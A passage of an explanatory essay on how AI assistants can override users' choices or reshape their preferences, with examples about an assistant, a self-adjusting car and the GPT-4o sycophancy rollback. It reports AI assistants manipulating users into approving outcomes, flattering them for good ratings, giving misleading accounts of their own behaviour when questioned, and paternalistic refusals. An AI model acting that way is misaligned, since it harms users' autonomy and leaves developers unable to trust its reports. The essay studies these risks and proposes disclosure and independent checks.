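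- On paternalism, they argue that an AI that replaces a user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering them, however good its intentions.

The position on immediate requests could itself become paternalistic. Someone who asks whether a friend's message was rude may just want a second opinion. A chatbot that replies by asking what they value in a friendship withholds an answer because of a theory about what is good for them.

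### Overriding people or serving their impulses

Carroll and colleagues describe a conflict like that of the smoker who forbids cigarette orders in January and places one in March. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to order fast food. The assistant may enforce a goal she has reconsidered if it refuses, or serve an impulse she disowns if it complies.

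A capable assistant can also remove the conflict by influencing Alice. It might soothe her worries about her health until she eats fast food without guilt, or exploit them until she is afraid to ask for it. In either case she may come to sincerely approve of the result, and her approval would then seem to confirm whatever theory of her deeper values the assistant started with.

Refusals are the easiest of these errors to notice. Alice can complain or order the food herself, so both she and the developer learn that something may be wrong. If the assistant instead serves an impulse or changes her mind, she may give it a thumbs-up. A developer who relies on ratings will therefore tend to correct refusals and overlook the other errors, which fits what happened with GPT-4o.

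That isn't a reason to favor refusing, because a system that has a strong theory of a person's deeper values and can talk them into it is probably more dangerous than one that orders the burger. When Williams and colleagues let the chatbots they had trained write out their reasoning before answering, the chatbots almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, but it shows how easily a language model can supply a kind-sounding theory of what someone needs.

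For choices that mainly affect Alice, the assistant should therefore usually do what she asks, perhaps after reminding her of her earlier instruction, and should avoid trying to change her attitudes. The main exception is when she has told it in advance to refuse, because it would then be enforcing her view of herself instead of its own view of her.

### Making influence easier to see and undo

Reversibility limits the damage from both errors, but it has to cover changes in the person as well as the action. A car can restore a 2-second gap at once, but a commuter who has spent a year getting used to 1.4 seconds may find the longer gap irritating. The car could return to the original setting for two weeks every six months and ask for a decision at the end, when the commuter has had time to readjust. The commuter would have to agree to this in advance. An undo button would do little for Bob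 because, as Carroll and colleagues warn, someone whom a system has already changed may ask to stay as they are.

Disclosure helps with changes that are too slow to notice. The car might show the commuter that they chose a 2-second gap in January, that the gap is now 1.4 seconds, and that the software proposed nearly all of the changes. The manufacturer could test whether the car is also changing what people want by giving some randomly chosen owners a car that never adapts and comparing the two groups' preferences after a year. It would need to compare more than the averages, because if the car shifted the preferences of 2% of owners by one second and didn't affect anyone else's, the average would move by only 0.02 seconds.

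Someone other than the system should prepare this information, since a system that can choose what people see can also choose what to disclose. Asking the system isn't a reliable substitute. When Williams and colleagues confronted a trained chatbot about treating some users differently, it tended either to refuse to continue or to "admit" that it tailored its answers.

Goals that people set for themselves before the system has had much influence on them give it a standard it didn't create. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to let users choose among several default personalities and give real-time feedback, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Choosing a personality lets people decide how agreeable they want a chatbot to be. Real-time feedback is riskier, because if developers also train on it, they will again reward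 whatever pleases people in the moment.

People also need a way to drop a goal, or Derek could never give up poetry. Like the smoker, Alice could set a waiting period in advance, so that her rule lapses only if she still wants to drop it a week after asking. During that week, the assistant should answer her questions but not raise the subject.
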